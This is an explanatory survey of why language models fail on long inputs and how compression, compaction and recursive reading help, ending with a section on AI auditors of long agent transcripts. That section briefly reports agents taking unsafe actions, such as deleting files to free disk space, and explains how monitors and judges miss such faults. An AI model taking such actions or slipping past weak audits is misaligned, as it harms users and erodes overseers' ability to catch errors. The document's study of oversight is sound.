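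Some problems that look alike differ in how hard they are for the model. It can easily check whether the last number and any one earlier number add up to a given total, because it can look for the exact number it needs. Checking whether the last number and any two earlier numbers add up to that total is hard, because the model can't tell from one earlier number alone whether a suitable partner exists.

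This account predicts that inferential load, the amount of information the answer depends on, causes failure. Padding the list of 600 records to a million tokens would not give the model more records to count, and a distractor matters only if the model mistakes it for something relevant. The account therefore gives no reason why extra tokens or distinct information would cause failure.

Schnabel and colleagues tested GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families without written reasoning, using 100 examples of each problem at each size. Most models did consistently well on the easy problems. On the hard ones, none did better than guessing with inputs of size 200, which are too short for long context to be a plausible cause. With hotel reviews, models were likewise much better at finding one negative review among positive ones than at deciding whether most reviews were positive.

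The limit is a hypothesis, and Schnabel and colleagues don't know what would cause it. In principle, the standard design can easily solve the majority problem, since an attention head that gives every item equal weight computes an average. If current models have such a limit, it probably comes from what they learn in training.

### What written reasoning can repair

Written reasoning removes this limit in theory. The model can attend to the input again with each token it writes, and what it writes stays in the text for later steps. Schnabel and colleagues prove that 2 bits and 3 tokens per step are enough to solve any problem a computer can solve, given enough steps. In practice, about 250 words of reasoning helped the ordinary models modestly, mainly on smaller problems. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose reasoning was not capped at that length, did far better on the hard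 problems and sometimes used more than 10,000 tokens.

The number of steps can itself become a problem. Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reasoning About Reasoning* that, for the same simplified model, the reasoning must grow at least in proportion to the input for the majority problem, the search for two earlier numbers and the search for a route. GPT-5.2's reasoning grew at roughly that rate, and its performance fell substantially when the researchers limited its reasoning. This helps to explain why models ran out of output tokens on OOLONG. Following a chain of references requires less reasoning because the number of steps depends on the length of the chain, not the input.

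Reasoning should be less useful when the model cannot find the evidence. Bansal and colleagues prove that, within one attention layer, the weight a generated token gives to the evidence sets an upper limit on how much of that evidence the token can carry. They asked Qwen3 models to find a bug in up to 10,000 lines of code or a faulty entry among up to 500 bank transactions. Reasoning helped on short inputs, but the benefit nearly disappeared on long ones. The longer inputs also had more places to check, so these tests do not isolate the effect of competition for attention. The proof also allows the model to recover if one generated token picks up the evidence, because later tokens can then use it.

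### Distances that are rare in training

Besides competition and limited bandwidth, which both concern the input's content, a third possible cause of failure is the distance between the evidence and the place where the model needs it. Many models, including the Llama and Qwen families, represent position by the distance between tokens, and long distances are rare in training.

In a training text of L tokens, L − i pairs of tokens are i tokens apart. A text of 2,048 tokens therefore has 2,047 pairs of neighbours but only one pair that is 2,047 tokens apart. Even if every text filled the window, the longest third of the distances would account for only a ninth of the pairs, and real texts are often shorter. *Why Does the Effective Context Length of LLMs Fall Short?* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that in a widely used collection of training text, distances above 1,536 made up less than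 5% of the total for a 2,048-token window. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues formally that training can change attention to a position only in proportion to how often that position occurs.

An and colleagues trained two models with 1.3 billion parameters, with context windows of 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. They counted a length as effective if the model could find at least two of four hidden numbers. The model with the larger window reached an effective length of about 1,400 tokens after 400 billion tokens of training, while the other needed around a trillion. But each model had encountered a distance of 1,280 tokens about 100 billion times when its effective length reached 1,280. How often a model encounters a distance in training therefore seems to matter more than the size of its window.

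A method called STRING can be applied to existing models without further training. It replaces long distances between tokens, which are rare in training, with shorter ones that are more common. In a model with a window of 128,000 tokens, STRING treats a token 100,000 positions back as if it were about 56,000 back. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, this raised the score of Llama 3.1 70B from 66.6% to 81.7% and that of Qwen2 72B from 53.7% to 84.6%. Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3 points.

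This is the most direct evidence for any of the three accounts, because the researchers changed the suspected cause without changing the text. It shows that unfamiliar distances caused much of the loss in two large models. But all the models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers can reduce the problem by training on more long texts.

The position account predicts that distance will hurt performance whatever the intervening text contains, even if the model cannot attend to it. Masking removes padding from the softmax sum, so the evidence competes with exactly the same tokens as in the short version. The answer also requires the same amount of information, and only the positions differ. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* reports losses even with masked padding, which points to position rather than competition.

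These results do not show that distance does harm in ordinary text, because Liu found almost no loss over the same distance when visible filler replaced the empty gap. Distance also cannot explain why Llama-3.1-8B lost up to 20 points when blank space came before both the evidence and the question, since the two were next to each other. Tens of thousands of low attention scores might dilute attention enough to cause that loss, or the blank space might be too unfamiliar to the model.

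### Matching the mechanisms to the results

*Oblivionis* (Shi, Ma and colleagues) divides a model's prediction error into the error an ideal model would make with the same context and the extra error the real model makes. More context reduces the ideal model's error but can increase the extra error, and the harm is smaller in larger models. This fits the finding that padding hurt stronger models less, but it does not identify what goes wrong inside them.

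*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a model's network is needed to reproduce its prediction of the next token. Rarer words required more of the network, which might be one way dense text places greater demands on a model. However, extra context often reduced how much of the network was needed. The main measurements used fragments of about 20 words and did not test whether needing more of the network led to wrong answers, so they provide little evidence about long-context failure.

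None of the three main mechanisms explains all the results. Hong and colleagues' finding that shuffled essays are easier to search does not follow clearly from any of them.

| | Competition for attention | Limited bandwidth | Rare distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence so far** | Measured in models, but not shown to cause the errors | Proposed; predicts which problems are hard | Shown by changing distances in models from 2024 or earlier |
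| Rivals hurt more than neutral text of the same length | Yes | No | No |
| Longer needles are easier to find | Yes | No | No |
| Models fail at counting even in short inputs | No | Yes | No |
| Written reasoning helps with counting | No | Yes | No |
| Masked padding lowers accuracy | No | No | Partly; the empty gap is also unfamiliar |
| Blank space before both evidence and question lowers accuracy | Possibly | No | No |
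| Removing random text helps about as much as removing related text | Only if random text competes strongly | No | Possibly |
| Replacing long distances with shorter ones raises scores | No | No | Yes |
| Shuffled essays are easier to search | No clear prediction | No | No |

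## Compressing the input or reading it in parts

Compression tests the density thesis by removing tokens while trying to keep the information, which makes the text denser. Padding makes it less dense by adding tokens with little new information. Suppose a tester halves the length of an essay of 12,000 tokens and 48,000 bits without losing any information. Its density rises from 4 bits per token to 8. If token count causes long-context failure, a model should do better on the short version. If bits per token cause it, the model should do worse. If the total amount of distinct information causes it, the model should do about the same. If distractors cause it, the result depends on whether the compression removes them.

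Real compression nearly always loses something, so a worse score may only mean that the answer has gone. Improvements are easier to interpret.

### Deleting predictable words

Selective Context, an early method, deletes the words that a language model finds easiest to predict. Li, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Compressing Context to Enhance Inference Efficiency of Large Language Models*, scored each token by its self-information:

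self-information = −log₂(probability of the token, given the text before it)

A token with a 50% chance of coming next carries 1 bit, and one with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries 10 bits. The method runs a small model over the text one sentence at a time, adds up the bits in each phrase, and deletes the phrases with the fewest. The result is hard for a person to read. One filtered research paper includes the phrase "a promising learning paradigm to design models have to how across over".

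Models still performed fairly well when the method removed half of the content. The researchers compared each model's answers with the same model's answers from the full text. Similarity in meaning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, fell from 0.909 to 0.887, and word overlap fell further, from 0.571 to 0.449. GPT-3.5 declined to answer 4 of 200 questions at this level, and 27 of 200 when the method removed 80%.

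This experiment could not have shown that compression helps, because it used the full-text answers as the standard. The texts were also shorter than 2,048 tokens, so there was probably little long-context failure to repair. The experiment does show that denser text is still usable, at least for summaries and simple questions.

### Shorter prompts that scored higher

A later method, LongLLMLingua, takes the question into account before deleting anything. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *LongLLMLingua*, used a small model for three steps:

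1. Rank the documents by how predictable the question becomes after the model has read each one, and drop the lowest-ranked.
2. Score each remaining token by how much easier it is to predict when the model has seen the question, and delete the tokens with low scores.
3. Delete fewer tokens from the documents that ranked highest.

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered Liu and colleagues' Wikipedia questions, each given with 20 passages, one of which contained the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the method cut the prompt to about a quarter of its length.

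| Prompt | Tokens | Answer in 1st passage | Answer in 10th | Answer in 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2,946 | 75.7 | 54.1 | 63.1 |
| LongLLMLingua | 748 | 75.0 | 71.2 | 74.7 |
| LongLLMLingua's document ranking only | 807 | 71.1 | 69.3 | 68.5 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 798 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 36.6 |
| Selective Context | 791 | 31.4 | 24.7 | 43.8 |
| No passages | 15 | 56.1 | 56.1 | 56.1 |

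The four compressed prompts are almost equally long, but their scores range from 24.7% to 71.2% when the answer is in the tenth passage. The choice of text to remove therefore mattered far more than the amount removed. Selective Context scored lower than the model did with no passages at all. It keeps text that is hard to predict, which includes many of the names and dates in distractor passages about the wrong person.

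Most of LongLLMLingua's gain came from dropping whole passages. Document ranking alone raised the score from 54.1% to 69.3% when the answer was in the tenth passage, and deleting individual tokens added only about two points. When the answer was in the first passage, removing three quarters of the prompt brought no gain. This is only weak evidence against length as the cause, because 3,000 tokens is short and the method may have deleted some answers, which would hide a small benefit.

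The prediction about distractors fits these results best of the four. But removing distractors also shortens the input. To separate the two effects, a tester could replace the deleted passages with neutral filler of the same length. Accuracy would stay high if the distractors had caused the failures and fall back if the length had. The distinction may matter more for longer inputs. In *The First Drop of Ink*, which started with 128,000 tokens, removing random passages helped nearly as much as removing related ones.

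Pruning also helped some tasks more than others. LongLLMLingua cut inputs averaging about 10,300 tokens to about 1,800 and raised the average score across a collection of tasks from 44.0 to 48.3. Scores on questions about several documents rose from 38.7 to 43.2, but scores on summaries rose only from 26.5 to 27.4. A summary draws on most of the text, so there is less irrelevant material to remove.

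The method depends on knowing the question. When Jiang and colleagues ranked documents without using the question, accuracy on prompts cut to half their length fell from 70.8% to 39.7% when the answer was in the tenth document. A new question therefore requires compressing the original text again.

### Packing text into a vector

Text can also be compressed into a vector, the list of numbers that represents a token inside a model. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) measured how much text one such vector can hold. They placed an extra vector at the start of a model's input and, without changing the model itself, trained the vector until the model could correctly predict at least 99% of a chosen text's tokens.

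Llama-3.1-8B could recover up to 1,568 tokens of prose from one vector, but only up to 792 tokens when the text was a random series of words. Earlier methods, which compressed text with a trained model, had rarely managed more than about ten tokens per vector without loss.

The researchers also measured the information that the vector supplied, as the reduction in the model's uncertainty about the text, in bits.

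| Model | Prose, tokens | Random words, tokens | Prose, bits | Random words, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 316 | 2,120 | 2,265 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,024 | 460 | 3,292 | 3,383 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,568 | 792 | 4,866 | 4,541 |

The largest model's limit for prose is about twice its limit for random words when measured in tokens, but only 7% higher when measured in bits. The model can already predict much of ordinary prose, so the vector has to supply only the rest. The limits were the same for stories published after the models' release, so the models were not simply recalling books from their training data. The older Pythia models fit this pattern less well, as their vectors supplied more bits for random words than for prose.

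Such a vector is not yet a practical way to shorten an input. Each text needs its own round of training, which takes a lot of computation, and Kuratov and colleagues tested only whether the model could reproduce the text. A model that can reproduce 1,568 tokens from a vector may still be unable to answer a question about them, since models sometimes fail to use evidence that they can reproduce from an ordinary prompt.

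### Turning text into images

*DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) compresses text by having a model read it as an image. (OCR, or optical character recognition, converts pictures of text into text.) The system divides a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image into 4,096 patches and condenses these into 256 image tokens. A small language model then writes out the text. The setting with the fewest image tokens uses 64 per page.

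When Wei and colleagues had a model read text back from images of pages, about 97% of the output was correct if the page had fewer than ten text tokens for each image token, and about 60% at a ratio of 20 to 1. They call the work an initial investigation and acknowledge that reading text back is not enough to validate image compression for long contexts. They leave needle tests to future work.

A language model can also fill gaps in a blurred page by guessing. *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (Liang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of the accuracy came from guesses, using images of ordinary English pages and of pages filled with random letters. Accuracy fell from 88.0% on English to 19.8% on random letters with 64 image tokens, and from 97.9% to 61.7% with 256. The random letters were legible, since PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional program that separates recognising characters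 from interpreting language, scored 89.5% on them.

Some of the errors look like corrections, so a reader who sees only the output has no sign that anything is wrong. DeepSeek-OCR turned the misspelling "ayreadl" into "already", and it read "Squeaker" as "Square" in a sentence with several absurd substitutions.

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy at high compression comes from guessing rather than reading. But all efficient compression relies on predictability, and the random pages contained much more information. A random mixed-case letter carries about 5.7 bits, while Shannon estimated about one bit per character for English. No method could fit both kinds of page into the same small space equally well. The result is still a serious reason for caution when compressing account numbers, passwords and names in code, which are hard to predict and useless if one character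 is wrong.

Liang and colleagues also found that all of DeepSeek-OCR's settings failed somewhere between 8,000 and 10,500 text tokens, and they suggest that image compression may make the long-context problem worse. This finding is weaker. DeepSeek trained the model with sequences of 8,192 tokens, so it may have failed simply because the texts were longer than that.

### Does capacity depend on tokens or predictability?

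The vector and image experiments both suggest that a compressed form can hold a limited number of bits, and so can hold more tokens when they are more predictable. Encoding a page of 600 to 700 text tokens as 64 image tokens compresses it about ten to one. At that ratio, DeepSeek-OCR was 98.6% accurate on ordinary text and 26.8% accurate on random letters.

This supports measuring information density in bits when the question is how much text will fit in a fixed space. But text with fewer bits isn't necessarily easier to search. In ordinary use, a model keeps a separate vector for each token rather than compressing the whole document into one. Yang and colleagues' invented biographies held fewer bits per token than essays but were harder to search because they resembled each other. Resemblance between passages affects what a model can find more than bits per token do.

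### Summaries for questions nobody has asked yet

Agents usually have to compress their history without knowing what they will need from it. When an agent's context window is nearly full, most systems use compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary. In OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, the model writes the summary. Claude Code first tries measures that take less compute, such as shortening large tool outputs.

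The software often keeps the full history in storage, but the agent continues from the summary. Writing a new summary from the full history for every question would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory*, published in August 2026, gives an example in which Claude Fable 5 reduces 800,000 tokens to 100,000. At the prices and speed of the time, the summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

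The paper proves that compaction is equivalent to a problem computer scientists have studied for decades. In that problem, Alice has the full history and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob must then use only that message to answer a question Alice didn't know in advance. The shortest summary that lets a model answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that lets Bob do the same. Known minimum lengths for messages therefore apply to every summary, however capable the model that writes it.

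How much a summary of the 600 customer records must store depends on which questions may be asked. If the only question is how many balances exceed 500,000, the summary needs about 10 bits to store the count. If the question could be about any one customer's balance, it needs at least 12,000 bits, because each of the 600 balances takes about 20. Compaction therefore reverses the usual order of difficulty. Counting is harder than looking up one balance when a model has the full list in view, but a summary can store the count in a few bits and must keep nearly the whole list to support lookups.

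*Context Compaction Theory* gives a similar example from software security. An agent lists the outside packages a program uses, and a user later asks whether any of them are on a list of packages with known vulnerabilities. If the user's list could contain any package, the summary has to identify the program's packages exactly. For 500 packages with 64-bit identifiers, the plain list takes 32,000 bits, and any summary that always allows a correct answer needs at least about 27,500.

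A Bloom filter saves space by accepting some errors. It records which items belong to a set, and it never misses an item that belongs but occasionally accepts one that does not. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would need only about 4,800 bits for the program's 500 packages. But if the user's list had 300 vulnerable packages and the program used none of them, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 95%.

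To see how a real system compares, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. They stated in advance that every question would be about whether a particular address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses on the list, and repeated the experiment three times.

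| What the model had | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The full list | 2% |
| A summary of about 14,000 bits | 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5% |
| A Bloom filter of the same size (calculated) | about 32% |
| Nothing (guessing) | 50% |

The summaries contained general features of the list, such as its many fake PayPal pages and sites about Montreal, and a warning that exact answers would be impossible. They used less than one bit per address, and at that size even the best possible method would have got about a quarter of the answers wrong. The researchers caution that another prompt, model or compaction service might do better.

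Opus 4.8 was right 98% of the time when it had the full list in its context window, half a million tokens of similar-looking addresses. For exact lookups like these, reading a long and dense input reduced accuracy far less than summarising it did.

Repeated compaction can't recover lost information and may lose more, because each new summary is based on the previous one. Codex displays a warning that "long threads and multiple compactions can cause the model to be less accurate".

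### Recursive language models, step by step

A system can also avoid the loss by keeping the whole input outside the model's context window and letting the model read it in parts. Zhang and colleagues do this with recursive language models, which work as follows:

1. The software stores the input as a variable in a Python programming environment. The model sees only the input's length, a short opening extract and instructions for accessing the rest.
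2. The model writes code that examines the input, for instance by printing a few lines or splitting it at line breaks.
3. The code can also send slices of the input to a language model, in a loop if necessary, and save the replies in new variables. These requests are called sub-calls.
4. The software runs the code. It adds only the length and a short extract of any printed output to the model's context, so the window fills slowly.
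5. The model writes more code based on what it has learned, until it stores an answer in a variable called "Final". The software returns the contents of that variable.

On OOLONG, for example, a program can use a model to classify each line and then count the results in code. The answer can also be longer than the model could write directly, because the program assembles it.

Recursion depth is the number of levels of sub-calls the system allows. At depth 0, the model can write code but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, sub-calls go to an ordinary language model. At depth 2 or more, a sub-call can start another recursive language model with its own programming environment.

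Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the sub-calls. Besides the two OOLONG tasks, their tests included research questions that each required information from several documents in a collection of 1,000.

| Method with GPT-5 | OOLONG-Pairs, 32K tokens | OOLONG, 131K tokens | 1,000 documents, 6M–11M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the window | 0.1 | 44.0 | did not fit |
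| Compaction | 0.1 | 46.0 | 70.5 |
| Recursive, depth 0 | 43.9 | 36.0 | 88.0 |
| Recursive, depth 1 | 58.0 | 56.0 | 91.3 |
| Recursive, depth 2 | 65.5 | 56.5 | 92.0 |
| Recursive, depth 3 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 92.0 |

The jump from 0.1 with compaction to 76.0 at depth 3 is the most striking result, but it is weak evidence about summaries. The 32,000-token input fits easily in GPT-5's window, and the compaction system summarised only when the context was full, so it may not have summarised anything. GPT-5 also had to write out thousands of pairs itself. More than half of the improvement appeared at depth 0, where the only help was code and a place to store the text and the answer.

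The document questions are a fairer test of compaction because the input was many times larger than the window. Compaction scored 70.5 on them, compared with 91.3 for recursion at depth 1. Part of that gap may arise because GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, wrote the summaries.

On OOLONG, GPT-5 scored 44.0 with the whole list in its context, 36.0 at depth 0 (without sub-calls), and 56.0 at depth 1 (with sub-calls). Code alone cannot reliably tell a question about a person from one about a place. Zhang and colleagues found that a second model, Qwen3-Coder, classified the questions line by line when it had sub-calls, but resorted to keyword rules when it didn't.

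The benefit of greater depth is less certain. OOLONG-Pairs has only 20 questions, and the rise on OOLONG from 56.0 to 58.0 is a difference of one task in 50. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such declines to syntax errors in the model's code, which spread when the sub-calls also have to write programs.

### A reproduction with mixed results

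Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, repeated part of the experiment with two other open-weight models. Both did worse at depth 2 than at depth 1 on OOLONG, and Kimi K2 did best without a scaffold (the software around the model).

| Model and task | No scaffold | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, OOLONG | 86.6 | 60.0 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, OOLONG | 0.0 | 42.1 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, needle test | 100 | 90 | 90 |
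| DeepSeek v3.2, needle test | 100 | 85 | 70 |

Each score comes from a single run of 20 questions. Kimi K2's fall from 86.6 to 60.0 amounts to about five questions, and its further fall at depth 2 amounts to one. DeepSeek's improvement from zero is misleading because, without the scaffold, it had found answers but written long explanations instead of using the required format.

Many of the failures came from operating the scaffold rather than from reading the text. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of code for printing the answer, rather than the answer itself. In one needle test, DeepSeek at depth 2 was asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics from memory. DeepSeek's average time on the needle test rose from 3.6 seconds without the scaffold to 344.5 seconds at depth 2.

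Wang concludes that deeper recursion makes models overthink, but input length may matter just as much. Wang's OOLONG inputs ranged from about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests the recursive version of GPT-5 was consistently better only above about 16,000. A scaffold adds opportunities for error at any length, so on short inputs it can easily lose more accuracy than it gains.

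### Which remedy suits which load

Whether to compress the input or read it in parts depends mainly on how much of the input is needed to answer the question, and on whether the question is known before compression.

| Kind of load | Suitable remedy | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One distinctive fact in an input that fits | Leave the input whole | Similar passages may still mislead the model |
| A few facts among many distractors, question known | Remove irrelevant passages, or search | Deleting the evidence |
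| A judgement about every item | Sub-calls on small parts, with a program to combine the results | Mistakes in the code, time and cost |
| A long chain of changes | Read the parts in order and let a program apply the changes | One misread change spoils the result |
| Continuing work, later questions unknown | A summary for current work, plus the searchable original | Relying on the summary for exact details |

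Making the text searchable may be enough for questions that need only a few facts. OpenCode, a coding agent running GPT-5, scored 94.0 when the 1,000 documents were stored in a file, slightly above the recursive models. The same setup scored only 4.8 on OOLONG-Pairs, which requires a judgement about nearly every line.

Reading in parts works best when a program can combine the results exactly. Lee's documents about room swaps met this condition, because each line could be understood by itself. A contract is harder to divide, since a definition on page 3 can change the meaning of a clause on page 90. A sub-call given only page 90 would misinterpret the clause, and the program could not detect the error.

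## What this means for AI systems that audit long records

When an AI auditor checks a long record, the passage that shows something is wrong may be far from the one it is reading, as it may be for a sub-call that sees only page 90 of a contract. Often the auditor also has no specific question to guide it, only an instruction to report any problem.

### Records and audit questions

AI auditors read transcripts of AI agents at work, code repositories, and collections of documents such as contracts or reports. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 agent transcripts, and those from software repairs average about 617,000 tokens. People can't check many such records by hand. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts took 84 hours to label 184 logs of failed runs.

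The questions an auditor has to answer differ in load.

| Audit question | Example | What the auditor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a known sign | Did the agent delete a backup? | Recognise one event |
| Tally events | How many commands failed? | Judge every step and count |
| Spot a contradiction | Does the final report disagree with an earlier test result? | Compare steps that may be far apart |
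| Reconstruct a chain | Where did the wrong total come from? | Trace an error back through every step that used it |

The amount of work in an audit depends on what the system is looking for. Checking for a known sign means finding one event, however long the record is. The work of keeping a tally grows in proportion to the record's length. The work of looking for an unspecified contradiction grows with the square of the length, because any two steps might conflict. The work of reconstructing a chain depends on how many links it has.

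Even a sign that an auditor knows to look for can take an unexpected form. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports 65 unsafe actions in agent runs, such as deleting files to free disk space. A keyword scan missed 77% of them.

Contradictions are worth looking for because the record often contains evidence against an error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) read 95 failed runs in full for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. In 72% of these runs, the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

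*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a chain. In a travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly hotel prices as the total for two nights. The mistake survived later planning and checks, even though the system corrected a different part of the budget. An auditor that looked only at the final budget might notice the wrong total but could not tell where it came from.

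### What "nothing wrong found" claims

Anyone can look at one step to check a report that an agent deleted a backup, but confirming that nothing is wrong requires checking every step and, for contradictions, every pair of steps. A needle-in-a-haystack score cannot support a report that nothing is wrong, because it doesn't measure how often the model would overlook a fault that nobody had described.

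The value of a clean verdict depends on how many faulty records the auditor passes. Rahman and colleagues built a benchmark called Traverse from 1,423 agent runs, some correct and some in which people had marked the first mistake. Of the 600 software runs, 306 were faulty, and Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 31.7% of those. The published figures imply that it passed 453 runs, of which 209, or 46%, were faulty. Since 51% of all the software runs were faulty, a clean verdict gave the reader almost no information. GPT-5.5 caught 82.0% of the faulty runs, and 29% of the runs it passed were faulty, but it also flagged 161 of the 294 correct runs.

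Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, report a more extreme case from a deployed system that takes food orders. Its automatic check flagged none of 100 test conversations, but a human review confirmed 23 defects in them. If the check had flagged some conversations, researchers could have used its known error rates to estimate the true number of defects. A count of zero can't be corrected this way, so it is compatible with almost any true rate.

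In a set of 220 conversations, an AI judge noted a suspected problem in 125. The scoring form had no suitable category for most of these problems, and the automatic check did not use the scores anyway. Neither length nor density explains this failure, since the conversations had only five to nine user turns.

A clean verdict also covers only what the auditor has read. The judge in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) receives only the first 600 characters of each tool result, and the software removes the middle of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. A judge that relied mainly on the end of a run would also miss many failures. Rahman and colleagues found that 84.1% of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct.

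AI agents that review code choose what to read. *Antaeus* (2026) compares such agents with a system that examines every function on its list for security flaws. On average, the system found a given confirmed flaw in more than 85% of repeated runs, while each of the agents found it in fewer than 60%. The system also raised more false alarms, which the paper attributes to the amount of code the system examined.

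Some faults are omissions, such as a required test that the agent never ran. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a text and a copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an F1 score of 69.6%, even though the inputs averaged only 5,000 tokens. (F1 combines precision, the share of reported omissions that are real, with recall, the share of real omissions that the model reports.) Newer models may do better, but an auditor's task is usually harder because it has no complete copy to compare with.

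### Benchmarks that locate errors in agent runs

Deshpande and colleagues asked eight models to list every error in a transcript, with its type and location. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with a combined score of 18.3% on research tasks and 5.0% on software repairs. Three models could not process the software transcripts. Nearly every model scored zero on errors in which the agent lost track of earlier information or instructions. Of all the error types, this one most clearly requires a model to compare distant steps.

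Scores on TRAIL were lower for longer transcripts, with a correlation of −0.38 between input length and success in locating errors. But the two sets of tasks used different agents, and *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that their transcripts differ substantially in structure as well as length. TRAIL therefore doesn't separate the effect of length from the effects of density or load.

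The Who&When benchmark, by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, gives the auditor the narrower task of naming the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. GPT-4o's accuracy fell nearly to zero on logs of 93 to 130 steps. Part of that decline would occur even if the model read long logs as well as short ones, because a random guess is right 10% of the time among 10 steps and 1% among 100.

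Several benchmarks from 2026 contain more runs or longer ones. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro inserts an error into a successful run and keeps the altered run only if it then fails, so the cause of the failure is known. In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) labelled natural errors in customer-service and coding runs. *DeFA* (2026) reports recent scores for both versions of Who&When.

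| Benchmark | Faulty runs | Average steps | Best accuracy on the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When Pro | 12,326 | 7.5 | 80.3% |
| Who&When | 184 | 22 | 52.7% |
| Traverse, software | 306 | 28 | 26.8% |
| Qi and colleagues, customer service | 400 | 29 | 52.8% |
| Traverse, computer use | 541 | 33 | 32.3% |
| Qi and colleagues, coding | 86 | 120 | 24.4% |
| LongRCA Bench | 1,140 | 156 | 24.1% |

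Accuracy tends to be lower where runs are longer, but the models, tasks and labelling rules also differ. Zhang, Feng and colleagues warn against attributing their results to length. On LongRCA Bench, all six methods did best on the shortest group of runs, but accuracy did not fall steadily after that. The best method's accuracy rose from 18.6% on the second-longest group to 23.6% on the longest.

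Longer runs also contain more distractors. Qi and colleagues had annotators mark every error in 50 failed runs. The annotators found 381 errors, but only one per run was decisive, and the agents later repaired 205 of the other 331. To an auditor looking for the cause of a failure, a repaired error looks much like the decisive one. The number of errors per run grew with length, and none of these benchmarks holds that number constant, so they cannot separate the effects of length and density either.

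*Failure as a Process* (2026) cites a study of 9,374 agent runs in which longer runs were more likely to fail, but the relationship reversed once the researchers accounted for task difficulty. If an AI auditor appears to do worse on longer records, that could likewise be partly because those records involve harder cases.

People also find long runs difficult. Two annotators labelling the same run for LongRCA Bench chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. Experts settled the disagreements, but a careful human reader would evidently score well below 100% on the benchmark. An approximate location may often be enough. On Traverse's software runs, GPT-5.5 found the exact step 21.9% of the time but came within three steps 48.7% of the time.

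Rahman and colleagues report that first mistakes are harder to locate in longer runs, even within one type of task. They also conclude that deciding whether a run contains any mistake does not get harder with length. Their evidence is that the best F1 score was 88.2% on computer use and 69.9% on software, although the runs were about equally long. That comparison is weak because a judge that flagged every run would score 85.7% on computer use, where three quarters of the runs were faulty, and 67.5% on software.

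Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on labelled runs to find the first mistake in a transcript, and it did so better than much larger general models. The transcripts were no shorter for the trained model, which suggests that length is not the only obstacle.

Most of these benchmarks contain only failed runs, so there is always something for the auditor to find. This means they cannot measure how often it would raise a false alarm on a clean record. Traverse includes correct runs, so it can measure this.

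### Model judges, code and documents

Studies disagree about whether model judges become less accurate as texts get longer. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), judges chose the better of two responses to an input of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 was right about 81% of the time at every length. The accuracy of a model with 4 billion parameters fell from 78.0% at the shortest length to 44.4% at the longest, though it could process only nine of the longest items. The items differed between lengths, so neither result isolates the effect of length. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the relationship between length and judge performance varied across six datasets, and on one of them some judges did better with longer texts.

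*The Oversight Gap* (2026) comes closest to isolating length in agent transcripts. It lengthened transcripts from 2 to 64 turns but always put the key information at the midpoint, and the surrounding turns gave no clue to the answer. Two of the seven models were nearly perfect on short transcripts but barely better than guessing on long ones. Their short-transcript scores did not predict this drop. The question stayed the same, but the added turns were tool calls and results, which add information as well as tokens.

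Tests on code and documents leave the same ambiguity. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collects 1,000 code reviews from 98 repositories and records the size of each change and repository and the number of connected files. Researchers could use this data to compare these factors, but large changes probably differ from small ones in other ways. *LongBench Pro* (2026) includes a task in which models look for contradictions and rule violations in real documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, but it uses different documents at each length.

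Extra context can also produce false alarms. In a case study, *AACR-Bench* (2026) describes strong models that read a lot of irrelevant surrounding code and then reported bugs they had not confirmed.

### Reading 400 steps in parts

Suppose an auditor has to check a record of 400 steps, which has 400 × 399 / 2 = 79,800 pairs of steps. If it reads the record in 20 separate chunks of 20 steps, each chunk contains 190 pairs, so the auditor sees 3,800 pairs together, or 4.8% of the total.

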